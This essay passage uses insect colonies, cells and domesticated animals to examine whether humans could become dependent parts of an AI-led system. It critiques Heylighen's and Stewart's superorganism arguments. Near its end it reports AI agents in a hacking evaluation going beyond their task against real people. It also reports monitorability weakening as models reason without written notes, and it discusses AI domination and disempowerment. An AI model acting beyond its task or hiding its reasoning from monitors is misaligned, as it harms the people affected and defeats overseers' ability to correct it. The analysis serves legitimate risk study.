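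Adult honeybee workers keep most larvae from becoming queens by controlling their food. They raise a few larvae in large cells and feed them royal jelly. The rest grow up in smaller cells, where they get too little food to become queens and develop into workers instead.

Bees of the genus *Melipona* raise queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't control how a larva develops. The predicted share of queens is 20% when the mother mates once, and up to 20% of *Melipona* females do become queens. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The surplus queens can neither work nor start colonies alone, and workers soon kill them. This is wasteful for the colony, but larvae evolve to take the risk because the few that succeed leave so many descendants.

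Some larvae evade control even where adults ration the food. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, a few larvae in small cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens raised but only 22% of those that go on to lead a colony. Because their chances of leading a colony are poor, only about 0.6% of the larvae in small cells become queens.

### Workers that eat each other's eggs

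A honeybee worker can't mate, but she has ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Selection gives her a reason to do so because she is more closely related to a son than to a brother or nephew. But an egg-layer does no other work, so the colony raises fewer young. As more workers lay eggs, each one's sons make up a smaller share of the males and each lost labourer matters more. In a large colony where nobody interferes, the share of egg-layers should settle at

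(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where r is the relatedness between workers. The results for three kinds of colony are as follows.

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness between workers | Predicted share of workers laying eggs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

The share would fall to zero only if r = 1, as between the cells of a body. A society of ordinary relatives therefore needs something besides kinship to stop its members from reproducing.

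In addition to kinship, honeybees have worker policing, which Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher discovered in 1989. Workers find and kill the eggs that other workers lay, but largely spare the queen's. They do not seem to be simply clearing away dead eggs, because they leave the queen's eggs alone even when those are dead. Workers' eggs can also be viable, since colonies that lose their queen can raise large numbers of workers' sons.

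Ant workers can eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports an experiment in which researchers gave worker-laid eggs to groups of ants without a queen. At first, at most 4% of the eggs survived for 24 hours. The researchers then kept some groups with worker-laid eggs for nine weeks, after which 77% of such eggs survived. Survival reached only 24% in groups kept with queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups kept with no eggs. The ants apparently ate fewer worker-laid eggs because they had grown used to them.

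*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where the queen or other workers killed those eggs more effectively, a behavior known as policing. In colonies with a queen, workers reproduced more in species where they were more closely related to each other. But in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, closer relatives reproduced less, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

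Ten species is a small sample, and species differ in many ways besides policing. The comparison within honeybees is more convincing. When a queen is present, 0.01–0.1% of workers reproduce. Without one, about 40% do, not far from the predicted 54%. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of policing, because workers that lose their queen can no longer raise more of her young, and they also no longer risk having their own eggs eaten. But the difference is so large that policing very probably accounts for much of it.

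Kinship helps to explain why workers police. A worker is related to the queen's son, her brother, by 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son, her nephew, is half her relatedness to his mother. With ten fathers in the colony, that is 0.15, so she gains by replacing a nephew with a brother. With one father it is 0.375, and she would do better to leave her nephew's egg alone. This would explain why closely related workers reproduced more in the 2006 study. In a larger comparison of 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to each other's sons.

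Workers also police in some species whose queens mate once, including the European hornet, which the relatedness calculation can't explain. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) emphasises that selection can also favour policing because egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. Both explanations probably hold to some degree. The second matters more for AI, because a system could suppress people's independence for the sake of efficiency without being related to them.

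Policing also leads to evasion, as it did among the digital organisms in Avida. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers spare, possibly because the eggs chemically mimic the queen's mark. Workers of two Asian honeybee species slip into colonies that have lost their queen and lay eggs there. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, their mother.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers think that insect societies would still function without coercion, though less efficiently. Even in the honeybee, the formula implies that 46% of workers would then work without laying eggs, and the figure for colonies with a single father is 86%.

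Kinship probably came before coercion. Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that mothers forced the first helpers to stay, although a mother would benefit from doing so. *Extraordinary siblings* explains that she is related by 1/2 to her own young but by only 1/4 to her grandchildren, so she gains if her daughter raises siblings instead of offspring. But the daughter loses nothing if she can raise as many full siblings as she could offspring, so selection would not favour resisting.

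### Points of no return

In many animals, a helper can still become a breeder. If the dominant female in a colony of *Polistes* paper wasps dies, another female can take over, mate and lay eggs. Boomsma and Gawne think biologists have confused such groups with a fundamentally different kind of society by calling both "eusocial", a term for groups that share the care of young and divide reproduction.

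Some researchers want to return to the view of the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who argued in 1911 that an insect colony resembles an organism if its queens and workers have different bodies. In such colonies, each female becomes a queen or a worker early in development and remains one for life. Workers never mate, so they can't produce daughters or found a normal colony. "Sterile" is a loose description of a honeybee worker, because she can still lay eggs that become males.

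Boomsma and Gawne call the origin of such castes a point of no return. By their count, ants, higher termites, hornets and their close relatives, and the bee group that includes honeybees and bumblebees have passed it. Some descendants have since become parasites and lost part of their caste system, but none has returned to the way its free-living ancestors bred. Bourke describes Boomsma applying the same test to other transitions. A bacterium becomes an organelle when its host permanently encloses it and the two reproduce together, and cells become a body when some of them commit irreversibly to serving the rest.

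West and colleagues use a different test, which also requires conflict to be almost absent. Boomsma and Gawne argue that the transition did not require peace, because conflict continues after it. In honeybees, for example, workers kill their brothers and young queens kill their sisters. If they are right, members of a group can permanently lose their independence while their interests still conflict, with no guarantee that harmony will follow.

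Humans have nothing like a worker caste. Celibate monks and the eunuchs who served emperors began life with the same reproductive potential as anyone else. Even a society that prevented most of its members from having children would not have passed Boomsma and Gawne's point of no return if the children born there could still become parents under a different government.

### Why people remain ambivalent

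Turchin's colleagues Heylighen and Campbell attributed much of the difficulty of human society to people's continued ability to reproduce. Sterility has removed most of the genetic competition among cooperating individuals in an insect colony, whereas people cooperate on an enormous scale while still competing to raise families of their own. Heylighen and Campbell concluded that evolution has made the human being "a profoundly ambivalent social animal", who often has to choose between the group's success and their own.

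The claim that genes for rebellion would not survive in social insects, because rebel workers can't reproduce, slightly exaggerates the contrast with human societies. Cape honeybees show that rebel workers sometimes can reproduce. But there is still a real difference in degree, so human societies have to keep managing a conflict that ants have largely settled.

Heylighen and Campbell describe four ways of limiting selfish behavior. In small groups, people watch each other and punish those who cheat. Larger societies teach people to restrain themselves, for instance by promising rewards after death to soldiers who die bravely. Law works without everyone sharing a belief, and markets limit greed by letting customers go elsewhere.

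Each method has weaknesses. Mutual watching fails among strangers, and shared beliefs break up as societies grow. Markets need another method to enforce their contracts. Law would be far too expensive on its own, since "you cannot put a policeman next to every citizen".

AI may remove that last limit. A system that could read everyone's messages and watch every camera would come close to assigning a policeman to each citizen, at a cost governments could afford. Much of people's freedom to act against a state's interests has depended on the expense of watching them. Cheap surveillance could make human societies more like a honeybee colony in how well they enforce their rules, without any change in human biology.

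### Rainey's verdict on human castes

In his 2023 paper, Rainey considers what it would take to turn human groups into evolutionary individuals resembling beehives. A government would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to leave and allow them to have children only with other members. A group that met some target, such as a certain size, would split in two and replace a group that had failed.

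Rainey doubts that this could sustain itself. Each group would be a genetic mixture, so nothing would ensure that a new group resembled the old one. People would also have strong reasons to break rules that disadvantaged them. The arrangement would last only as long as someone outside the groups kept imposing it, and he finds it hard to imagine who could.

The situation would change if each group had a single reproductive line, equivalent to a queen. Everyone else would serve only to keep that line going. Members of a group would be close relatives, new groups would resemble their parent groups, and selection among groups could gradually remove people's ability to evolve independently. Rainey calls such a division "an infinitely remote possibility" and says it would be "truly horrific" from the viewpoint of people alive today.

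His judgement of the odds seems right for any human government, since none has lasted long enough. An AI system that could outlast governments would be a better candidate for the outside enforcer he could not picture. It would still have to control human reproduction for many generations, with no obvious gain, since it could get obedient labour much sooner by building robots.

### Did farming already make humans a colony?

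The economists Lisi Krall and John Gowdy think people became part of something resembling an insect colony when they began to grow grain. Krall (2023), in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, describes hunter-gatherers as largely self-reliant, because each person knew how to find food. About 6 to 10 million people were alive when farming began some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago.

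Grain changed this through a feedback loop. People could store it, and since they could not predict the next harvest, they grew as much as possible. The surplus fed people who did not farm, such as soldiers and craftsmen, and let the population grow. More people could then divide the work further and cultivate more land. Individuals came to depend on a system that none of them could run alone, and Krall regards modern capitalism as an elaboration of it.

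Krall's main evidence that this is more than a feature of human culture comes from ants and termites that grow fungus for food. They have no culture in the human sense, but they too have large populations, an elaborate division of labour and individuals who can't feed themselves alone. She suggests that farming pushes very different species towards the same form of society, and that people may have much less power to change their economy than they think.

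She calls the result an "economic superorganism" but says clearly that humans are not biological superorganisms. Carmel and colleagues present her as describing a transition in individuality, though she mostly asks whether farming should count as a major transition.

The main objection to counting human social evolution as a transition in individuality is that societies don't reproduce as units. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, accepts that people have become more dependent on each other, but denies that this makes a society an evolutionary individual. A beehive produces daughter hives that resemble it, whereas societies mostly grow, shrink, conquer each other or persist. Human societies also have no reproductive caste. McShea, on whom Nejad Kourki partly draws, adds that differences between human occupations are mostly behavioural and usually reversible,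 whereas a worker ant can't become a queen.

Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016), in *Biological markets explain human ultrasociality*, object on different grounds. They think people joined large societies because these offered more partners to trade and cooperate with, which helped individuals leave more descendants. On this view, selection among groups is not needed to explain the change. They also point out that many of the harms Gowdy and Krall attribute to farming, such as patriarchy, made people's lives worse without reducing their number of descendants.

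These objections refute the claim that farming turned human societies into biological individuals, but they don't refute most of Krall's argument. People can become trapped in a system they depend on even if the system never reproduces. But Krall may understate how much control people have, since farming societies have differed enormously in how they treat their members.

### People and AI without kinship

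Humans and AI systems share no genes, so Hamilton's rule gives no grounds for expecting either to make sacrifices for the other. Kinship leads to altruism because a gene for helping spreads when the helped relative reproduces. AI models learn from human writing, which could be seen as a kind of inheritance, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers mention "cultural relatedness", a similarity in behaviour that people get from common cultural ancestors. But an AI model that writes like people would not spread any further if people had more children.

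Without kinship, people and AI could still cooperate through payment, persuasion, goals that developers build into the AI, or force. Unrelated animals use some of these methods. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but sometimes cheat by eating the client's skin or mucus instead. Clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to others, or chase the cheater, and chased cleaners cheat less afterwards. This works because the client can leave or retaliate. A person with a choice of AI providers is in roughly the client's position, but someone who needed a single system for food and medical care would not be.

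Persuasion can achieve more than payment because it works even when nobody is watching, as ancient rulers found when they promised an afterlife. It could also help people and AI settle real disagreements. But an AI system that talks to people every day could persuade them to accept arrangements that are bad for them.

The closest insect counterpart to built-in goals is the feeding of larvae. Nurse bees determine what a larva will become by controlling what she eats, and developers try to shape an AI system by controlling its training. The bees' method is reliable because selection has refined it over millions of years, whereas developers are still working theirs out on systems that change every few months. In *Melipona*, the adults lose control over a larva when they seal her cell, because they can no longer reach her. Developers have a similar problem when they can't tell what their training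 is producing. They can retrain a system later, though, while a bee can't turn an adult queen into a worker. An AI system that ran schools and chose what children read would instead be in the nurse's position towards people.

Coercion can work among unrelated parties, because whoever does the punishing may benefit directly. Its effects depend on who has the power to use it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers observe that coercion typically makes members of insect colonies less equal, while in human societies it often promotes fairness and limits exploitation. They report that, across 15 small-scale societies, cooperation was higher where people punished the uncooperative more. In such groups, most people can punish as well as be punished. Rules that people enforce on AI companies, and that courts enforce on everyone, could have the same effect. If an AI system could punish people and they could do nothing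 in return, its coercion would resemble that in insect colonies, but without the relatedness that limits conflict there.

The comparison with sterile workers makes childlessness look more important than it is. Enslaved people in the American South had children, and slaveholders profited from those children. Elizabeth I had no children and ruled England for 44 years. An AI-led system could dominate people who had as many children as they wanted, and a falling birth rate would not by itself be a sign of domination.

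The comparison can also obscure how much a worker gains, in evolutionary terms, from the colony's success. When a worker bee feeds the queen's larvae, she is usually helping copies of her own genes into the next generation, and policing mostly adds to a willingness to work that selection would have favoured anyway. A person working for an AI-led system would have no such stake in its success. Wages, shares or a vote could give people a stake, but they would have to secure and keep them.

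## Why some theorists judge the fate of the parts benign

Hochberg, Turchin and Heylighen all thought that people could become parts of something larger without being worse off. Heylighen has defended this view in the most detail, and his argument doesn't require the whole to be kind. But a fate that is benign in one sense of the word may be dreadful in another.

### Four meanings of "benign"

A benign fate could mean, at the least, that the part survives, as an individual or as a kind. It could also mean that the part multiplies, which is roughly what biologists mean by evolutionary success, or that its life is good for the part itself. Or it could mean that the part would agree to the arrangement if it were informed and free to refuse.

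| Part | Persists | Multiplies | Fares well | Would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red blood cell | For about four months | No | Presumably feels nothing | Cannot agree or refuse |
| Mitochondrion | Its lineage has, for about two billion years | Yes | Presumably feels nothing | Cannot agree or refuse |
| Broiler chicken | Its kind does, but each bird lives about six weeks | Enormously | Often badly | Hard to believe |
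| Working horse | Its kind does | No, numbers collapsed | Those still alive probably do better | Perhaps the survivors, but not the slaughtered |
| Honeybee worker | Only as long as the colony needs her kind | Very rarely | Unknown | Cannot agree or refuse |

Broiler chickens multiply but suffer, while horses became scarce and the remaining ones probably live better. Evidence that a part is treated benignly in one sense is therefore weak evidence that it is treated benignly in the others. Cells and mitochondria have the longest record of stability among the precedents, but we can't learn anything from them about welfare or consent, which most people would ask about first.

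Either welfare or consent can also be present without the other. A volunteer firefighter agrees to work that may injure her. If a system had trained someone to be content, they might feel fine in a life they would once have refused.

### Heylighen's defence of the superorganism

Heylighen describes global society as a superorganism, an organism-like system whose parts are themselves organisms. He compares it more to a sponge, whose cells can also survive alone, than to an ant nest, and he accepts that people remain ambivalent members. The objection he met most often was that this is totalitarianism presented as science. He answered it in 2000 in *The superorganism*, on Principia Cybernetica Web. In a longer answer, the journal article *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) argues that integration should make people freer.

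Part of his case is economic. As a society divides its work more finely, people can choose from more kinds of education and more occupations. Cheaper transport and communication let them travel, publish and buy what they like. Integration also brings new rules, but he thinks good rules add more freedom than they remove. Drivers can't choose which side of the road to use, for example, but the rule lets them drive almost anywhere without hitting each other. He rejects the idea that people are freer outside society, since a person living alone in the wild spends most of the day looking for food and shelter.

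He also expects integration to weaken tyrants. In his view, totalitarian regimes arise because a person or small group wants to keep power, and are much older than modern technology. When organisations depend on one another, it is harder for any one of them to dominate. A command economy also works badly because it gets too little feedback. Soviet planners could not work out how many shoes people needed, and such inefficiency contributed to the system's collapse.

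In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, also from 2000, Heylighen cites statistics on life satisfaction in different countries. People are happiest where they have enough health, wealth, security, knowledge, freedom and equality, and he expects a more integrated world to supply more of each. These statistics are better evidence on whether people fare well than anything we could learn from mitochondria. But they compare societies that people run, and they don't separate the effects of integration from those of money or democracy.

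The most original part of the defence relies on a theorem about control.

### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, worked out how many different responses a system needs to cope with its surroundings. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states or actions available.

Suppose a greenhouse faces nine kinds of weather, and its heating has three settings. Suppose also that under any one setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature. A given temperature can then occur at most once per setting, so it can cover at most three kinds of weather. Whichever settings the gardener chooses, the greenhouse will have at least 9/3 = 3 different temperatures over the year. To hold it at a single temperature, the gardener needs at least nine settings. In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, there are at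 least D/R different outcomes.

Heylighen applies this to organisations. A management that tried to direct every detail would need as much variety as all its departments combined, which is hopeless in a large organisation, so it does better to delegate. In his example, a hospital hires a cleaning firm. The managers specify which rooms to clean and how clean they should be, then check the result, but leave the method to the firm. He also cites a related law from the Finnish cyberneticist Arvid Aulin, which states that the better the parts control their own work, the fewer levels of supervision an organisation needs.

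Heylighen therefore thinks that a superorganism should give its members as much autonomy as possible and encourage them to use different strategies. A collective in which everyone thought alike, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, would compete poorly. Even an ant colony needs some ants to stray from the trails that others have laid, because if every ant followed them, the colony would starve once the food at the end ran out.

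This argument is stronger than Butler's hope that machines would be kind to people because they needed them. It gives any whole that faces an unpredictable world a selfish reason to leave its members alone.

### What requisite variety leaves open

Ashby's law requires enough variety, but it doesn't set how much each part should have. In the greenhouse, a tenth setting may add nothing. Heylighen's conclusion that a superorganism should "maximize" the autonomy and diversity of its members goes well beyond the theorem.

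The law also doesn't specify where the variety must come from. In 2000, people were the only plausible large-scale source of new strategies, so a society that wanted variety needed free people. An AI-led system could get at least some variety from AI, by training several different models or by giving thousands of copies different instructions and comparing what they try. It would then have less reason to keep people free, just as Turchin's case for creative freedom weakens once machines can do creative work.

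People might still supply variety that AI could not. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and even models from different companies learn from much the same text. People have bodies and local knowledge and grew up in different places, so they could notice things that all the models miss. But this would only justify keeping some people different from each other, not leaving everyone free. A whole can benefit from variety even when the parts that supply it fare badly. The body makes T cells with a vast range of receptors so that a few will match whatever germ appears, and most of these cells die in the thymus before meeting any germ.

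Another weakness of the hospital example is that the cleaners choose their methods, but the hospital chooses the task and the standard. Delegation of this kind does not let people choose their own goals. Heylighen also writes that a higher level has to step in when the parts are "incapable of making the right decisions". If AI came to make most decisions better than people, by the system's own standard, the principle that now favours leaving people alone would favour overruling them, without any change to Ashby's mathematics.

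### Choice, tyranny and Heylighen's own mechanisms

The other steps have a similar problem, and Heylighen's 2007 article contains most of the material needed to see it.

He describes how clients bypass a supplier when they find a cheaper way to get the same thing. A company that receives its news by email stops paying for printouts and the couriers who delivered them. He expects machines to take over mental work after physical work, but thinks new niches will open as old ones close. Winemakers used to throw away huge quantities of grape seeds until the seeds became a raw material for medicines, which created work for new suppliers. But nothing in this account ensures that a person fills the new niche. He points out that people can change occupation, whereas most cells specialise early and permanently. This advantage helps only if other occupations are available, and eventually there were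 none for working horses.

Interdependence limits domination when each side can hurt the other by leaving, but much less when only one side can leave. The same fall in transport and communication costs that makes organisations interdependent also leads them to merge, and Heylighen notes that in some industries, such as computer operating systems, this could end in a global monopoly. The same could happen in AI, since a few companies already train the leading models.

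His account of the Soviet collapse is also less comforting than he intended. Feedback measures how far a controller is from its own goal. A planner with good enough data could produce the right number of shoes and still imprison anyone who complained about the government. If bad information helped bring down totalitarian states, AI that supplied good information could make them last longer.

Heylighen called his forecast mostly an extrapolation, because freedom and democracy had been spreading for decades. That was reasonable in 2000. But Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, found that global freedom declined every year from 2006 to 2024, the same period in which most of the world came online. This shows that freedom can decline while integration increases, though it doesn't prove that integration made people less free.

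He might reply that control in a superorganism is distributed, not held by a dictator. John Stewart, an evolutionary theorist at the same research centre in Brussels, gives a reason to doubt that this makes people free. In *Evolutionary Possibilities* (2017), he discusses tribes in which shared norms keep order without a ruler. Members who broke those norms, even by inventing something useful, risked harsh punishment from everyone else. Stewart thinks people in such a society can be less free to innovate than the subjects of a state, because nobody has the authority to change the rules.

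### Termites and cockroaches

Heylighen ends both his 2000 page and his discussion of freedom in the 2007 article by asking whether the reader would rather be a social termite or its solitary cousin, the cockroach. He finds neither attractive, and concludes that people dislike comparisons with insect societies mainly because insects are simple creatures, rather than because they live in colonies.

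He is probably right about termites, but the question compares two species. Termites evolved from cockroaches over a very long time, and each insect was born into the life it led, so no individual lost anything by the change. People who became dependent parts of an AI-led whole could experience both conditions in one lifetime. They would have had plans, skills and political rights beforehand, and would know what they had lost.

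The comparison with the cockroach is also too easy. A cockroach has far less to lose by joining a colony than a person does, because its solitary life is already governed by a few simple rules. A fairer question would be whether people who already run their own lives, and know how the alternative works, would choose to switch.

Heylighen thinks that people will choose integration because its benefits are so great, and he would let others stay out as long as they did no harm. But he writes in the FAQ that those who take part will gain such an advantage that others must imitate them "if they don't want to be left behind". People could therefore join without having much choice, like the outsiders in the Cybernetic Manifesto.

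### Stewart on making service pay

Stewart tries to specify how a society must work for its members' interests to coincide with the common interest. His condition is "consequence-capture", meaning that everyone receives enough of the benefits and harms that their actions cause to others.

Suppose clearing a shared ditch costs a farmer $20 worth of work and saves the village $100, including $5 for the farmer. A selfish farmer will leave the ditch blocked. If the other villagers pay the farmer $30 to clear it, the farmer comes out $15 ahead and they still gain $65. With payments like this, and penalties for people who take without contributing, members can serve the whole without caring about it.

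The rewards and penalties need an organiser, which Stewart calls the manager. It can be a separate agent, such as a government or a chief executive, or a set of rules that every member carries, such as a tribe's norms or the genes in a body's cells. He argues that complex cooperation hardly ever evolves without a manager, because free riders destroy it. In his ideal society, helping the disadvantaged would be as profitable as launching a popular breakfast cereal.

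Stewart acknowledges that a manager may put its own interests first, and he thinks managers first appeared as plunderers. Some then found that they gained more from a steady harvest than from a single raid, which gave them a reason to keep the group productive. A manager's interests fully match the group's if it also can't move to another group after ruining its own, and if its group competes with many others, so that badly managed groups die out.

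Stewart points out that human societies mostly fail the second condition. There are fewer than 200 sovereign countries, too few for strong selection among them, and a single global society would have no competitors. An AI system that managed the whole world would have no better-run rival to replace it. By Stewart's reasoning, the evolutionary process that aligned managers in cells and bodies would then not protect people.

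He wants constraints inside a society to have the same effect as fierce competition between states, which he doesn't recommend. He counts Magna Carta and elections as early steps. He considers elections a blunt tool because voters choose between two or three packages of policies every few years, like shoppers who have to buy four years' groceries at once. He proposes a hierarchy in which each level of government answers to another, with a constitution at the top. Whether people could hold an AI manager to a constitution is an open question, which his theory can't settle because it assumes that somebody can impose the constraints.

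Even perfect consequence-capture might not be good for people. Stewart defines free riders as those who take benefits and give nothing, or too little, in return, and his manager suppresses them. If AI did nearly all the useful work, most of humanity would fit that definition. He would presumably answer that a society can make a good life for its citizens the goal, in which case people would not have to contribute to be provided for. That is a good answer, but then the goal protects them, and rewarding service is only a means to it.

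### Who is in control in 2026

In the FAQ, Heylighen also says he thinks the Global Brain, his name for the intelligent network of all people and their computers, could not escape human control, because its participants control it together. He says it is "not an autonomous system" that could suddenly stop obeying, and that it would cease to exist if people stopped using it.

Collective control can be very weak, even without AI. No single driver can end a traffic jam, though every driver in it contributes to it. Heylighen knew this, and compared the Global Brain to a market, which responds to what people want but also produces crashes and pollution that hardly anyone wants. He suggested that an international body representing all users should step in when necessary.

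Today's AI agents differ from his network more fundamentally, because they can act on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, described one case in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During a test of hacking skills, its agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind and tightened its security before resuming most of its work. It counts the incident as one of several across the industry.

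People can correct such behaviour only if they notice it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One common way to monitor an agent is to have another AI model read its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

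One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitoring a model by reading its notes reveals less when the model needs fewer of them.

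This is evidence about what overseers can see, and it doesn't show that people have lost control. People are still closely involved in AI research at the leading companies. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it.

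OpenAI published similar evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

It is unclear how long this will last. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design and train its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report had a noticeably different emphasis. The evaluation organisation METR found rapid progress in the abilities that AI research needs, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI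 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Heylighen's assurance therefore describes fairly accurately who directs the work in late 2026, but it is a poor guarantee, especially if reviewers become unable to follow the work they approve, as Estep fears.

### "Something plus brain"

The FAQ argues more broadly that AI will not replace humanity, because evolution keeps its successful instruments and builds on them. It concludes that the future belongs to those who extend the human brain, and that "something plus brain will be always greater than just something". Heylighen allows one exception, that humanity might destroy itself.

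But evolution often eliminates structures that it earlier produced. Red blood cells lose their nuclei, and the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost their mitochondria after acquiring a substitute. The formula also leaves out the time and money a person uses and the mistakes they make. Adding a person helps a system only if their contribution outweighs these. Chess used to support Heylighen's view, because teams of people and computers could beat computers alone in the mid-2000s. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

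For now, human brains clearly add something in AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human technique brought. The test used a single paper, and an unusually successful idea may be a hard standard, but the result is good evidence that people were still worth including in October 2026. The claim that human brains will always add something is much bigger, and no experiment on current models could support it.

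### A network made of people

A fair reply to much of this criticism is that Heylighen's project was different from AI research. In the FAQ he writes that AI researchers want to create an independently intelligent system, whereas he wanted to amplify the intelligence that people already have, alone and together. His Global Brain would learn which web pages belong together by tracking which ones people read in succession. Its only goals would be those of its users.

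Most of his argument holds for a network like that. People supply the variety, so suppressing their differences would make the network stupider. There is no separate agent that could stop obeying. Brains are always worth including because the system consists largely of brains. Giving the network the ability to improve itself would change this, and he warned that people would first have to make sure it could not develop in ways they didn't want.

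The boundary is less clear in the 2007 article, where he expects the network to support creative intelligence "without need for human supervision" and eventually to carry out decisions as well as make them. But the intelligence still comes from what people do online. Google's original ranking method, one of his examples, treated a page as trustworthy if other trustworthy pages linked to it. If people had stopped making links, the rankings would have become outdated. A language model also learns from what people have written, but once trained, it can keep working after people stop writing.

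## Which precedents fit humans and which do not

The biological precedents, like Heylighen's defence of the superorganism, depend on conditions that may not hold for humans. The table compares all five on six questions. In the last column, "known" marks what is true in late 2026, "conjectured" a prediction that nobody can check yet, and "open" something people can still decide.

| | Body cells | Mitochondria | Kept animals | Working horses | Sterile workers | Humans under AI-led integration |
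|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole still need the part? | Yes, but not any particular cell | Nearly always, though a few hosts found substitutes | Farms need what the animals yield, while most owners simply want their pets | Mostly not, since engines took over | Yes, but not any particular worker | Known: AI needs people for now. Conjectured: for how long |
| Who controls the part's reproduction? | The body, through signals | Mostly the host's genes | Mostly the keeper, but less so for cats and street dogs | The owner | Adult workers, through feeding and policing | Known: mostly people themselves. Open: whether this lasts |
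| What aligns their interests? | Very close kinship | Passing to the next generation together | The keeper's profit or affection | The owner's profit, while it lasted | Kinship and policing | Known: not kinship. Open: built-in goals, laws, shared ownership |
| Can the part resist or withhold its contribution? | Cancer cells do, and usually die with the body | Selfish variants can spread but cannot leave | It can balk or escape, but not bargain | It could balk, which became pointless | A few lay eggs, which other workers often eat | Known: people can strike, vote and refuse. Conjectured: how well this works once AI can replace them |
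| Is the change reversible? | Hardly ever, though a few cancers now live as parasites | No known case | Sometimes, as with dingoes | Herds can live wild, but the jobs never came back | No known lineage has returned to its ancestors' way of breeding | Known: people can relearn skills. Open: whether they keep the teachers and records |
| Can the part fare well or badly? | Presumably neither | Presumably neither | Both, from pampered pets to lame broilers | Both | Unknown | Known: both. Conjectured: which is likelier |

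Being needed by a larger whole has protected each kind of part but not the individuals. A body needs red blood cells, a poultry company needs chickens and a bee colony needs workers, but each can easily replace any single cell, chicken or worker. The parts would have bargaining power only if many of them stopped contributing at once. Humans, unlike cells, chickens and bees, can organise this, at least for now.

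The table contains no clear example of a part that lived well because it shared the interests of the whole. The interests of part and whole match best in bodies, complex cells and insect colonies, but those parts presumably feel nothing or may feel very little. Chickens and horses can certainly suffer, but little connects their interests with their owners' apart from profit or affection. The table therefore gives no clear support for expecting close integration to be good for people.

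Whether a change is reversible seems to depend on what the part has lost. Red blood cells, mitochondria and honeybee workers all lack something they would need to live and reproduce independently. Horses and many dogs can still feed themselves and breed without help, and some populations have become feral. People resemble horses in that their bodies are complete. They would probably lose knowledge first, and they can write knowledge down.

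### Which future each comparison fits

Mitochondria fit a future in which people and AI each need something that only the other can supply. This might happen if AI systems ran hospitals and power grids while the factories that made their chips still needed human technicians. The comparison draws attention to what would stop either partner from exploiting the other, and for how long, but it leaves out whether the people would live well.

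AI might also keep people without needing them, as owners keep pets. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be bad for people even if the AI were kind. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without regard for their interests. A dog's owner has that power even when he doesn't use it. On this view, superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in every area, would dominate humans even if it always treated them well.

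This argument may prove too much, since an all-powerful and loving God would also make everyone unfree by Pettit's standard. Some people would gladly trade this kind of freedom for a cure for cancer. But Sparrow is right that an AI system's goodwill and its power are separate matters. When we think about pets, we ask what AI would value in people and easily forget to ask whether people could overrule it.

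Pets also differ in how much freedom they have. Human Progress counts house cats as only partly domesticated, because people don't fully control their breeding. A cat that can choose its mate and move in with the neighbours is in a better position than a pug, even if their owners are equally fond of them.

Working horses fit a future in which AI does most of people's jobs and people can no longer earn a living. It would then be unclear who would provide for them and whether they could insist on it, which is the main worry in Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment. The comparison leaves out the possibility that AI will have aims of its own. Tractors had no aims, and the farmers who chose to buy them could have kept their horses if they had been willing to bear the cost. An AI system that managed the farm might also overrule the farmer.

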